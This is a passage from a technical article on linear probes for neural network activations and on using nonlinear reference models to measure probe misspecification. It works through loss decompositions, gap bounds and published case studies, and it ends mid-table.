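# Using a nonlinear reference model to detect error in linear representation probes

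## Linear probes and the models used to check them

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to predict a property of a neural network's input from the numbers the network computes while processing that input. The property can be almost anything with a label, such as the tense of a verb, the latitude of a city, or whether a medical claim is correct. When a probe predicts well on new examples, researchers conclude that the network's internal numbers carry information about the property. A bad score is harder to interpret, because a linear model can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, and the property may depend on them in a way that no weighted sum captures (statisticians then call the model misspecified). One check is to train a more flexible model, called a nonlinear reference model or simply "the reference", on the same numbers and labels and see how much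 better it does on the same held-out data.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word). The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers at many different locations. Probes are now used in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes in its Gemini models to guard against requests for help with cyberattacks.

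### Layers and activations

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), combines its entries using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new vector. The vector a layer computes for a given input is called that layer's activations. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one vector per token. In Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta, these vectors range from 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version to 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

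There is a vector for every token, so the researcher has to pick one or combine several. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used the last token of a place's name, while Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, averaged over all the tokens of a prompt. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 ways of choosing or combining vectors on 17 concepts. For moderately difficult concepts, the best method beat the usual last-token rule by 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

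### Making a probe

The researcher first freezes the network's weights so that only the probe trains. The researcher then runs each example through the network, saves the activations at the chosen layer, and pairs each saved vector with a label. Finally, the researcher fits the probe on some of these pairs and scores it on the rest.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, for example, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested whether four language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters carry a signal about the correctness of medical answers. They drew 500 questions from a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam and paired each question once with its right answer and once with a wrong one. They gave each model every question-answer pair with a request to judge the answer, and saved the activations at the last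 token of the question, before the model had generated anything. They trained on 400 questions and tested on the other 100, which makes 200 test cases. They kept both versions of a question on the same side of the split so that a probe could not earn part of its score by recognising a question from training.

Held-out data matters more here than in many other uses of linear models, because a linear classifier with 800 training cases and a few thousand activations per case can usually match any set of training labels perfectly. Mishra and colleagues checked for this by training a probe on shuffled labels. It scored 0.488 on held-out questions, close to chance.

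Every linear probe computes $w^\top x + b$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a vector of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. The three common estimators differ in how they arrive at $w$:

- Logistic regression, for yes-or-no properties: $\hat p = 1/(1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)})$, with the $w$ and $b$ that minimise log loss on the training data.
- Ridge regression, mostly for quantities: $\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the training activations and $y$ holds the labels.
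- Difference of class means: $w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$, the average activation vector of the positive cases minus that of the negative cases.

The $\lambda$ in ridge regression penalises large weights, and most researchers add a similar penalty to logistic regression. Ridge can also handle categories if each one is coded as a column of zeros and ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses ridge this way to predict the base form and inflection of words. The difference of means requires only two averages and no optimisation.

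### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on the cut-off between yes and no. In the medical study, average accuracy was 0.703 at the standard cut-off of 0.5 and 0.733 at the cut-off that best separated the classes. Accuracy also depends on how common each class is. If 95% of cases are negative, a rule that always answers "no" is 95% accurate.

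AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, removes both problems. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, $P(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-}))$, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The medical probes reached between 0.733 and 0.802, depending on the language model. (Those figures are probably a little generous, since the researchers picked the best layer using the same held-out questions on which they report the score.)

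Probes that predict quantities are usually scored by $R^2 = 1 - \sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2 / \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2$, where $\bar y$ is the average label. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. $R^2$ can be negative on held-out data. For probes on the largest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark report an $R^2$ of 0.911 for the coordinates of places around the world, but only 0.359 for places within New York City.

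Log loss measures the error in predicted probabilities as $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i [\,y_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\,]$, where lower is better. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A probe that always predicts 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693, while a single true case given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a good AUC and a poor log loss. The medical probes ranked answers fairly well, but their predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 0.34 on average.

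### Why researchers prefer linear probes

Linear probes are used partly because they need little computation. The network computes its activations anyway, so a monitor built on them adds only the work of the probe. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes match or beat language-model monitors of around a billion parameters with orders of magnitude less computation. But this argument favours probes in general more than linear ones, since the best probes in the Gemini work contain small neural networks and still take very little computation to run.

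Linear probes have an advantage in training because fitting one is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note. The fit therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and two researchers with the same data and settings should end up with essentially the same probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) refitted one of the New York City probes and got an $R^2$ of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219. Kramár and colleagues saw probe scores vary a good deal with the random starting point, especially for nonlinear designs.

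Researchers probably justify linear probes most often by their small number of parameters. A linear probe on the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 weights per predicted quantity, while the small neural network that Gurnee and Tegmark trained for comparison has more than a million. Researchers worry that a flexible probe may learn the task by itself and so reveal little about the network being probed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by giving words arbitrary labels, which a probe can only memorise. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more training data.

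Pimentel and colleagues, as Belinkov describes, argue against preferring simple probes. They say that anyone estimating how much information the activations hold should use the most complex probe available, because a weak one will underestimate it. The choice of probe sometimes makes little difference to the conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy overall but did not change how the models compared or how accuracy rose and fell across layers.

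A linear probe also yields a direction. Its weight vector $w$ has as many entries as the activations, so a researcher can intervene by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations mid-computation and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used such interventions to make a language model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They found that the difference of means classified about as accurately as logistic regression but gave directions with a stronger effect on the output. They attribute this to logistic regression tilting its direction to cancel out other features that overlap with the one of interest, which helps classification but moves $w$ away from the feature itself. A small neural network has no single $w$ to add, because the direction in which its score rises varies with the input.

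Linear probes often work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists board positions in the game Othello, the sentiment of film reviews, political leaning and the release dates of books among the properties that researchers have found in linear form. It also lists exceptions, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and numbers, which lie on a spiral. The list of successes calls for some caution because, by the survey's count, a substantial fraction of this literature uses linearity as a working assumption, and researchers who fit only linear models will mostly report linear findings.

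### The comparison with a nonlinear model

Researchers can use several kinds of nonlinear model as the reference. A small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), passes the activations through one or more hidden layers before producing a score; Mishra and colleagues used a single layer of 128 units. A kernel method compares a new activation vector with the training examples and bases its prediction on the most similar ones. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which sorts cases by whether particular inputs exceed particular thresholds. A quadratic model keeps the linear probe and adds a weight for every product of two activations, $w^\top x + x^\top W x + b$. Oldfield and colleagues treat the linear probe as the first terms of a longer polynomial of this kind.

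The performance gap is the reference model's score minus the linear probe's on the same held-out data. It is small in the published cases above. For places around the world, the MLP probe on the largest Llama-2 model reached an $R^2$ of 0.926, against 0.911 for the linear probe. For New York City, the MLP did worse than the linear probe, 0.312 against 0.359. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as strong evidence that the model represents space linearly. In the medical study, the MLP gained 0.037 AUC on average, which Mishra and colleagues did not consider meaningful. But Agarwal decided in advance that any concept with a gap of 0.03 or more would fail a linearity check. The field has no agreed cut-off, and papers have drawn opposite conclusions from gaps of almost the same size.

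In a hypothetical case where the gap is large, a researcher tests the middle layer of a language model for information about whether two people named in a sentence come from the same country. The dataset has 4,000 sentences, half of each kind, with 800 in the test set. The linear probe scores an AUC of 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing because the sampling error for a test set of that size is about 0.02. A small neural network trained on the same activations and labels scores 0.97 on the same test set.

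If the researcher had used only the linear probe, they would naturally have reported that the layer does not encode the property. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema reasoned this way in a 2018 study quoted by Belinkov, writing that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues are more careful, writing that low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough.

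A linear probe can miss information that is present in a representation. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the test error of their linear probes fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. Such layers cannot add information about the digit, so the information the later probes used was already present earlier, in a form that a linear model could not use. In the Othello work, as Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes on the same kind of network reached 99% once the researchers relabelled the pieces as the player's own and the opponent's.

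But the activations might hold only the two people's names. The neural network could then have reached 0.97 by learning from its training examples which names go with which country, and the language model itself might never make the comparison. So we can't tell from the 0.97 whether the property is absent from the layer or the linear probe is unsuited to finding it.

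## What it means for a linear probe to be misspecified

The linear probe's score of 0.52 in the same-country case has three possible explanations. The information may be missing, it may be present in a nonlinear form, or the researcher may have had too few examples to find the right weights. The probe is misspecified only in the second case. Splitting the probe's loss into parts helps separate these causes.

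### The three parts of a probe's loss

Let $h$ stand for the activation vector and $y$ for the label. Under squared error, the best possible prediction from $h$ is the conditional mean $\mu(h) = E[y \mid h]$, which is the average label of all cases that share the same activations. The best linear prediction, $\ell(h) = \beta^\top h + \beta_0$, uses the weights that minimise expected squared error over the whole population of cases. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, define these weights without assuming that $\mu$ is linear, so every property has a best linear predictor, however poor. Finally, $\hat g(h)$ is the probe that the researcher actually fits to a limited sample. Its expected loss on new cases is

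$$E[(y-\hat g(h))^2] = E[(y-\mu(h))^2] + E[(\mu(h)-\ell(h))^2] + E[(\ell(h)-\hat g(h))^2].$$

- The irreducible error, $E[(y-\mu(h))^2]$, would remain even for someone who knew $\mu$. It comes from noise in the labels and from information that the activations lack.
- The misspecification, $E[(\mu(h)-\ell(h))^2]$, is the average squared distance between the best linear predictor and the best predictor of any kind. It is zero exactly when $E[y \mid h]$ is linear in $h$, and more training data does not reduce it.
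- The estimation error, $E[(\ell(h)-\hat g(h))^2]$, is the cost of finite data and imperfect training. It includes the effect of a ridge penalty, which deliberately moves the weights away from $\beta$.

The parts add up exactly because all the cross terms vanish. Buja and colleagues derive from the definitions that the noise $y-\mu(h)$ is uncorrelated with every function of $h$, and that the nonlinearity $\mu(h)-\ell(h)$ is uncorrelated with every linear function of $h$, including $\ell(h)-\hat g(h)$.

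Log loss splits in the same way, with probabilities in place of means. The irreducible part is the conditional entropy $H(y \mid h)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activations are known, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses to measure how much a representation tells us about a label. A probe's log loss exceeds this entropy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, a classic identity that *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds on. Some of that excess would remain for the best logistic regression with unlimited data, and this remainder is the misspecification. It is zero exactly when the log-odds are linear in the activations:

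$$\ln \frac{P(y=1 \mid h)}{P(y=0 \mid h)} = w^\top h + b.$$

Real data will almost never satisfy either condition exactly. *Models as Approximations II* (2016), which extends the theory from least squares to other kinds of regression, calls well-specification "a mere ideal". The practical question is how large the second part is. Researchers can't compute it directly because $\mu(h)$ and the conditional entropy are unknown, so they have to approximate both with a flexible model that has its own estimation error.

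### A worked example

Suppose that the activations are two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that

$$y = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = 0.25.$$

The four terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 0.25, so $y$ has variance 1 and $R^2$ is one minus the loss. The product $x_1x_2$ is uncorrelated with each feature because knowing $x_1$ alone doesn't help predict whether the product is positive. The best linear probe is therefore $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which has an $R^2$ of 0.50. A model that can multiply the two features reaches 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is noise.

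| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Average label | Best linear prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The average label is high when both features are positive and equally low in the other three cases, so the property is a logical "and". The best linear prediction is off by 0.5 in every row, so the misspecification is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The linear prediction also falls from 0 when only one feature is positive to −1 when neither is, although the average label is the same in both cases. Anyone who read the two weights as a description of the property would wrongly conclude that each feature contributes to it independently of the other.

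With a third activation, $x_3 = x_1x_2$, the label becomes $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 + \varepsilon$, which is exactly linear, and the best linear $R^2$ rises to 0.75. The probe is no longer misspecified, even though $x_3$ adds no information, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine it. Misspecification therefore depends on the format of the information and on the kind of model used to decode it. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", also treats a format as usable only relative to assumptions about the decoder. The untrained layers that Alain and Bengio probed are another example of this dependence.

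The $R^2$ of 0.50 does not by itself reveal any of this. Here are three situations in which a linear probe gets that score:

| Situation | Irreducible error | Misspecification | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations $x_1$, $x_2$; unlimited training data | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The same, but the label has no product term and the noise has variance 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Activations $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and 97 irrelevant ones; 200 training cases | 0.25 | 0 | about 0.25 |

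A nonlinear model would help in the first situation and more data in the last, but nothing would help when the loss is all label noise. The 0.25 in the bottom row comes from a standard approximation, in which least squares with $p$ weights and $n$ training cases adds an estimation error of about $p/(n-p)$ times the variance that the best linear predictor leaves unexplained. With 100 weights and 200 cases, this factor is 1.

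Estimation error can be just as large in real probes. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) predicted people's birth years from the 4,096 activations of a layer in the smallest Llama-2 model. They split 8,000 prompts 80/20 and fitted a least-squares probe with no penalty. With labels scaled to variance 1, its squared-error loss was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out ones. The same approximation puts training loss at $1 - p/n$ times the unexplained variance. A training loss of 0.05 then implies an unexplained variance of about 0.14 and a held-out loss of about 0.39, close to the observed 0.38. If that is right, roughly 60% of the held-out loss was estimation error. A ridge probe, which is also linear, reduced the held-out loss to 0.28.

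### Cases that test the definition

Exclusive-or is the extreme case. Suppose the property is present when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have different signs. The two features together determine it completely, so the irreducible error is zero, but neither feature is correlated with it. The best linear probe gives both features a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 every time. Its $R^2$ is 0, its AUC is 0.5 and its log loss is 0.693, all of which is due to misspecification. The same-country property would behave this way if there were only two countries and the layer held each person's country as a separate feature. Accuracy is misleading here because some linear classifiers get 75% of cases right by separating one of the four sign combinations from the other three. Logistic regression will not find these classifiers because its best weights are zero.

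A property can also depend on how far an activation lies from zero, regardless of sign. Lee and colleagues' survey of linear representations includes a recurrent network that uses a concentric code of roughly this kind for token position. As a simple example, let $y = h^2$ for a single activation $h$ in three datasets that differ only in the range over which $h$ is evenly spread. Between −1 and 1, the high values at the two ends cancel out, so the best line is flat with an $R^2$ of 0. Between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.94. Between 1 and 2, the slope is 3 and the $R^2$ is 0.99.

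Buja and colleagues prove that the best linear weights depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the conditional mean is nonlinear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a study of income and education. If income follows one curve for everyone but men and women in the study differ in education, a linear model will find different slopes for the two groups, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that education pays off differently for men and women. Similarly, two researchers who probe the same layer for the same property can get different probe directions if they use different sentences, even with unlimited data. A dataset that covers only a narrow range of activations can also make a badly misspecified probe look well specified.

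The choice of loss matters as well. Suppose that one activation takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and that the property is present in 10%, 20% and 90% of cases at those values. The log-odds are −2.2, −1.4 and 2.2, which do not lie on a line, so logistic regression is misspecified. Its best fit predicts 4%, 32% and 84%, for a log loss of 0.412, while the true probabilities give 0.384. But the fitted and true probabilities rank the three values in the same order, so both give an AUC of 0.87. The same happens whenever the link between the weighted sum and the probability is monotone (it only ever rises) but has a different shape from the one the probe assumes, so comparing models by AUC will show no gap. With many activations, this holds only if the probe also finds the right direction. Given enough data, logistic regression does so if the activations are normally distributed. Otherwise,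 assuming the wrong shape for the link can tilt the direction.

Noisy labels mostly add to the irreducible error. If annotators flip 10% of yes-or-no labels at random, a well-specified linear regression stays well specified, because the conditional mean shrinks towards 0.5 but remains linear. A logistic regression can become misspecified. After the flips, no case has a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the log-odds level off at about −2.2 and 2.2 and can no longer be linear over a wide range of activations. This distortion is again monotone, so the linear probe can still reach the best possible AUC, although the flips lower that AUC.

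### Linearly decodable and linearly represented

A feature is linearly decodable from a layer if a linear probe can predict it well. Researchers often then say that the network represents the feature linearly, which can mean several things. Lee and colleagues define it in terms of decoding. For a fixed model, layer, feature, dataset, loss and tolerance, the feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the activations has an expected loss within the tolerance. Fixing the dataset is sensible because the best linear weights can depend heavily on it. But this definition doesn't test whether the probe is well specified. Label noise alone can push a correctly specified probe's loss above the tolerance, and a misspecified probe will pass if the tolerance is generous enough.

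Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use "linear representation" to mean that activations are built as a weighted sum $h = \sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is a fixed vector for that feature. Decoding the features linearly requires a separate set of probe vectors $b_i$ such that $b_i^\top h \approx z_i$. Suppose a layer has a single activation, $h = z_1 + 2z_2 + 3z_3$, and at most one of the three features is present at a time. The activation is an exact weighted sum of the features, and its value identifies which one is present. But no linear classifier can detect the second feature, because the activation is 2 when that feature is present, which lies between the values for the other two, 1 and 3.

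Garg and colleagues show that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at once, a nonlinear method can recover every feature from on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ activations, while linear probes need at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$. In a layer whose width is between these two values, a nonlinear model may recover features that linear probes miss, even though the layer stores each feature along a direction. A linear probe can therefore be misspecified for a property that the network represents linearly in this sense.

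The opposite also happens, and a property can be linearly decodable when the layer is not organised around it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, study this with a definition much stricter than decodability. They say that a network implements a "linear world model" of a set of properties $z$ if its activations have the form

$$h = Wz + c + r,$$

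where $c$ is a constant and $r$ is a remainder that is uncorrelated with $z$ and has little variance compared with $Wz$. In other words, the properties must account for most of the variation in the activations.

Their first proposition shows that if a layer of random, untrained nonlinear features of the input is wide enough, some linear function of it predicts any sufficiently smooth property to any desired accuracy. Misspecification can therefore disappear simply because a layer is wide. This happens because such a property can be written as an average over all possible random features, which a layer with $d$ of them approximates as a sample mean approximates a population mean, with a squared error that shrinks as $1/d$. The width that guarantees success is $kK^2R^2/(\epsilon\delta)$, where $k$ is the number of properties, $K$ limits the size of a single feature, $R$ measures how complicated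 the properties are, $\epsilon$ is the squared error allowed and $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky draw.

To tell such a layer from a linear world model, Kutluozen and colleagues run the regression backwards and predict the activations from the properties. The reverse $R^2$ is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the properties explains. Their second proposition puts it at

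$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\text{variance of } Wz}{\text{variance of } Wz + \text{variance of } r},$$

with variances summed over all activations. If two activations equal two properties exactly and 98 others of the same variance are unrelated to them, a linear probe has a forward $R^2$ of 1 while the reverse $R^2$ is 0.02. They also derive a ceiling. For $r$ linearly independent properties, the reverse $R^2$ cannot exceed the share of variance in the layer's top $r$ principal components (the $r$ perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most).

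They tested this in a simulation with two properties, the coordinates of a random point in a square. They turned each point into 256 random cosine waves and fed these to a small neural network, which they either left untrained or trained to report the two coordinates through a linear readout. With about 100 activations, the untrained network had a forward $R^2$ near 1, but its reverse $R^2$ levelled off at about 0.2. At a width of 1,024, networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reached a reverse $R^2$ of 0.99, and those trained without it reached 0.78. The forward $R^2$ was 1.000 for both, so a linear probe could not have told any of these networks apart. A network trained to report two coordinates through a linear readout would be expected to end up nearly linear in them. The effect of weight decay is more interesting, because both sets of trained networks had learned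 the same task.

Pretrained vision models fall in between. Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and probed for the 12 coordinates of their positions. For a mid-sized version of Meta's DINOv3 model, the forward $R^2$ was 0.91, against 0.66 for the same architecture with random weights. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.19 against 0.02, or about 31% of the ceiling against 4%. Five other pretrained models gave similar results, and on photographs of celebrities the pretrained models reached 28 to 36% of the ceiling. Within the DINOv3 family, positions could be decoded more accurately from larger models (0.91 against 0.86 for the smallest) but explained less of their variance (0.17 against 0.26).

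On simpler images, an untrained network can score higher than a trained one. For pictures of a single plain shape, DINOv3 had a reverse $R^2$ of only 0.09, while its untrained counterpart had 0.61. The untrained network's activations varied mostly along one or two directions, and basic properties such as the shape's position and size explained most of that variation. Kutluozen and colleagues found that even raw pixels can score 0.84 on another set of simple images, so a high reverse $R^2$ does not show that a network has learned anything. Some of their comparisons on simple images also changed sign when they encoded the same properties differently.

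A low reverse $R^2$ is easy to over-interpret too. If a layer represents 1,000 unrelated properties, each along its own direction and with equal variance, the reverse $R^2$ is 0.001 for each, yet many researchers would call that a textbook case of linear representation. Kutluozen and colleagues doubt that we should expect general-purpose models to meet their definition. A low value does rule out the claim that the property is one of the main axes along which the network organises its inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues think that much of the literature on "world models" inside networks relies on this claim.

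Researchers can also test a claim about representation by changing the inputs. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, calls a property weakly decodable if a probe works on new cases like those in training, and strongly decodable if the same probe works without retraining on systematically altered inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues drew their scenes in two visual styles, which allows this kind of test. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. The DINOv3 probes therefore depended partly on the style of their training images, which their scores within one style could not have shown.

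A probe with almost no loss of any kind can still give a false picture of a layer's geometry. Emneby and colleagues probed a small transformer for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the three hidden states of a random process. They fitted the probe to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error, and the squared error was below 0.0001. But the activations had a variance of only about $10^{-8}$ along the directions the probe used, and editing the activations along those directions barely changed the network's output. A ridge probe with a higher error, 0.004, used directions where the variance was about 5. A researcher who relied on the near-perfect probe to find where the network represents these probabilities would be badly misled. Comparing the probe with a nonlinear model would not expose the mistake, because the probe leaves almost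 no error for a better model to remove.

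## What a performance gap proves

The reference beats the linear probe by 0.45 AUC in the same-country case, which suggests that the layer holds the property in a nonlinear form. A gap can also arise because the linear probe has too little data or a poorly chosen penalty, and a badly trained reference can miss a real nonlinearity. The three-part split of the linear probe's loss shows how much of a gap each of these can explain.

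### The gap identity

Let $L_{\text{lin}}$ and $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the expected losses of the two fitted models on new cases, and let $L^*$ be the irreducible error. Write $M$ for the misspecification and $E_{\text{lin}}$ for the linear probe's estimation error. For the reference, a single term $X_{\text{ref}}$ covers everything it loses relative to the best possible predictor, whether its own family is too narrow or its training data too few. Then

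$$L_{\text{lin}} = L^* + M + E_{\text{lin}}, \qquad L_{\text{ref}} = L^* + X_{\text{ref}},$$

and subtracting gives the gap in loss:

$$G = L_{\text{lin}} - L_{\text{ref}} = M + E_{\text{lin}} - X_{\text{ref}}.$$

The irreducible error cancels because both models use the same activations and labels.

None of the three remaining terms can be negative, so dropping $X_{\text{ref}}$ gives a lower bound on the misspecification, $M \ge G - E_{\text{lin}}$. In the earlier example with two features and their product, the best linear probe has a loss of 0.50, of which 0.25 is misspecification. A reference with a loss of 0.40 gives a bound of 0.10, and a better one with a loss of 0.30 gives 0.20. The bound gets tighter as the reference improves, but it never exceeds the true value of 0.25.

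The identity holds for any loss, including the error rate, if every term uses that loss. On exclusive-or, logistic regression gets 50% of cases right and a good reference gets all of them, so the gap is 50 points. The best linear classifiers get 75% right, so only 25 points of the gap are misspecification. The other 25 count as estimation error, but more data will not remove them, because logistic regression minimises log loss, not the number of errors. It is cleaner to compute the gap in the loss that the linear probe is trained to minimise.

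### Ruling out the linear probe's own estimation error

Adding only a ridge penalty cut the held-out loss of Emneby and colleagues' linear birth-year probe from 0.38 to 0.28. A neural network with a well-chosen penalty might have beaten the unpenalised probe by as much even if the property were perfectly linear. So the linear probe needs the same training cases as the reference and equally careful fitting, including a penalty chosen from a wide range by cross-validation (scoring each candidate on parts of the training data left out of the fit).

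Tuning reduces the estimation error but doesn't remove it. To estimate what is left, a researcher can plot a learning curve of the linear probe's held-out loss against the amount of training data. Suppose the loss is 0.50 with 2,000 cases, 0.44 with 4,000 and 0.41 with 8,000. The drop halves with each doubling, as expected if estimation error is proportional to $1/n$. Under that assumption, the remaining error equals the last drop, 0.03, so the best linear predictor would have a loss of about 0.38. If the reference reaches 0.33 on the same 8,000 cases, the gap is 0.08, of which at least 0.05 is misspecification.

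This extrapolation can be too optimistic. If each drop is about 0.7 times the one before, the error is falling like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the remaining decrease is about 2.4 times the last drop. You need at least three or four points on the curve to tell these patterns apart.

The estimation error is hardest to judge when the linear readout isn't trained. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of an MLP-based readout minus a linear accuracy, and takes a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. The linear accuracy appears to come from the logit lens, which applies the language model's own output layer to activations from an earlier layer. The MLP-based readout adds a learned correction to the activations before applying the same output layer. A learned linear correction might close much of the gap, so a large gap could also mean that the earlier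 layer encodes the information linearly, along directions that the output layer doesn't use.

### Zero and negative gaps

A gap of zero means only that the reference's excess loss equals the linear probe's misspecification plus its estimation error. These three quantities could all be zero or all be large.

*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a study of audio-language models, compared linear and MLP probes at 19 layers across four models. The MLP's accuracy minus the linear probe's ranged from −4.1 to +0.4 points, with a mean of −1.0. These gaps don't establish the paper's conclusion that its linear probes are close to the best accuracy any probe could reach. At the layer where the MLP trails by 4.1 points, it must be at least 4.1 points below the best possible accuracy, sampling error aside, because the linear probe already does that much better. An MLP that far below the best possible accuracy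 can't show how close the linear probe is to it. The linear probes may well be close, but the evidence would have to come from a reference model that at least matches their accuracy.

A high linear score is better evidence of a linear representation than a small gap is, because misspecification can't exceed the linear probe's total loss. In Gurnee and Tegmark's world-places data, the linear $R^2$ of 0.911 leaves at most 0.089 of the label variance for misspecification, regardless of the reference model's score. For New York City, the linear $R^2$ is only 0.359, so misspecification could account for up to 0.641 of the variance. The MLP did worse than the linear probe there, so the lower bound is zero and the comparison hardly narrows the range. The case for a linear representation of space is therefore much stronger for the world than for New York, although neither dataset shows a large gap.

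*Model Internal Sleuthing* computes its "linear separability gap" from selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones. For inflection and word identity, the gap is mostly near zero or negative in English but positive in several model families for Turkish. The paper notes that the MLP sometimes gains accuracy on a word's base form while the selectivity gap stays negative, and it attributes much of the extra accuracy to memorisation. That may be right, but the subtraction can also hide a real nonlinearity. If an MLP gains 3 points over a linear probe on the real labels and 5 on the arbitrary ones, the selectivity gap is −2, which leaves the 3-point gain unexplained.

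### The comparison as a falsification test

Because the bound works in only one direction, the comparison is best set up as an attempt to refute linearity:

- Null hypothesis: the best prediction of the property from these activations is linear, so $M = 0$.
- Prediction: no reference, however flexible, will beat the linear probe on new cases by more than $E_{\text{lin}}$.
- Rejection rule: reject linearity if the gap minus an allowance for $E_{\text{lin}}$ is further above zero than sampling error can explain.

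If the gap is too small to reject linearity, how strongly the result supports linearity depends on whether this particular reference model would have detected a nonlinearity if there had been one.

Published versions of the rule are looser. Mishra and colleagues write that a linear direction does not fully capture the signal if a deeper classifier "substantially improves" the AUC. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states that a significant gap would indicate nonlinear representations, and that high linear performance would suggest linear encoding. Neither statement accounts for the linear probe's estimation error.

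*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful if its accuracy clearly exceeds that of probes fitted to shuffled labels. This comparison tests whether the activations predict grammaticality at all, not whether the relationship is linear. A badly misspecified probe can pass easily, as the probe with an $R^2$ of 0.50 in the earlier example would. A test of linearity needs simulated data that keep the linear relationship and leave out only the nonlinear part.

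The null hypothesis also depends on the score. A gap in log loss is evidence against the claim that the log-odds are linear, while a gap in AUC is evidence against the weaker claim that some weighted sum ranks the cases as well as possible. A researcher who cares about the probe's direction should therefore look for a gap in AUC as well.

With a good reference model and a large enough test set, the test will reject exact linearity for nearly any probe, so reporting the lower bound on $M$ with its uncertainty is more useful than reporting only the rejection.

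### Sampling error in the gap

Suppose that a linear probe gets 1,700 of 2,000 test items right and the reference gets 1,780, a gap of 4 percentage points. The results break down as follows:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
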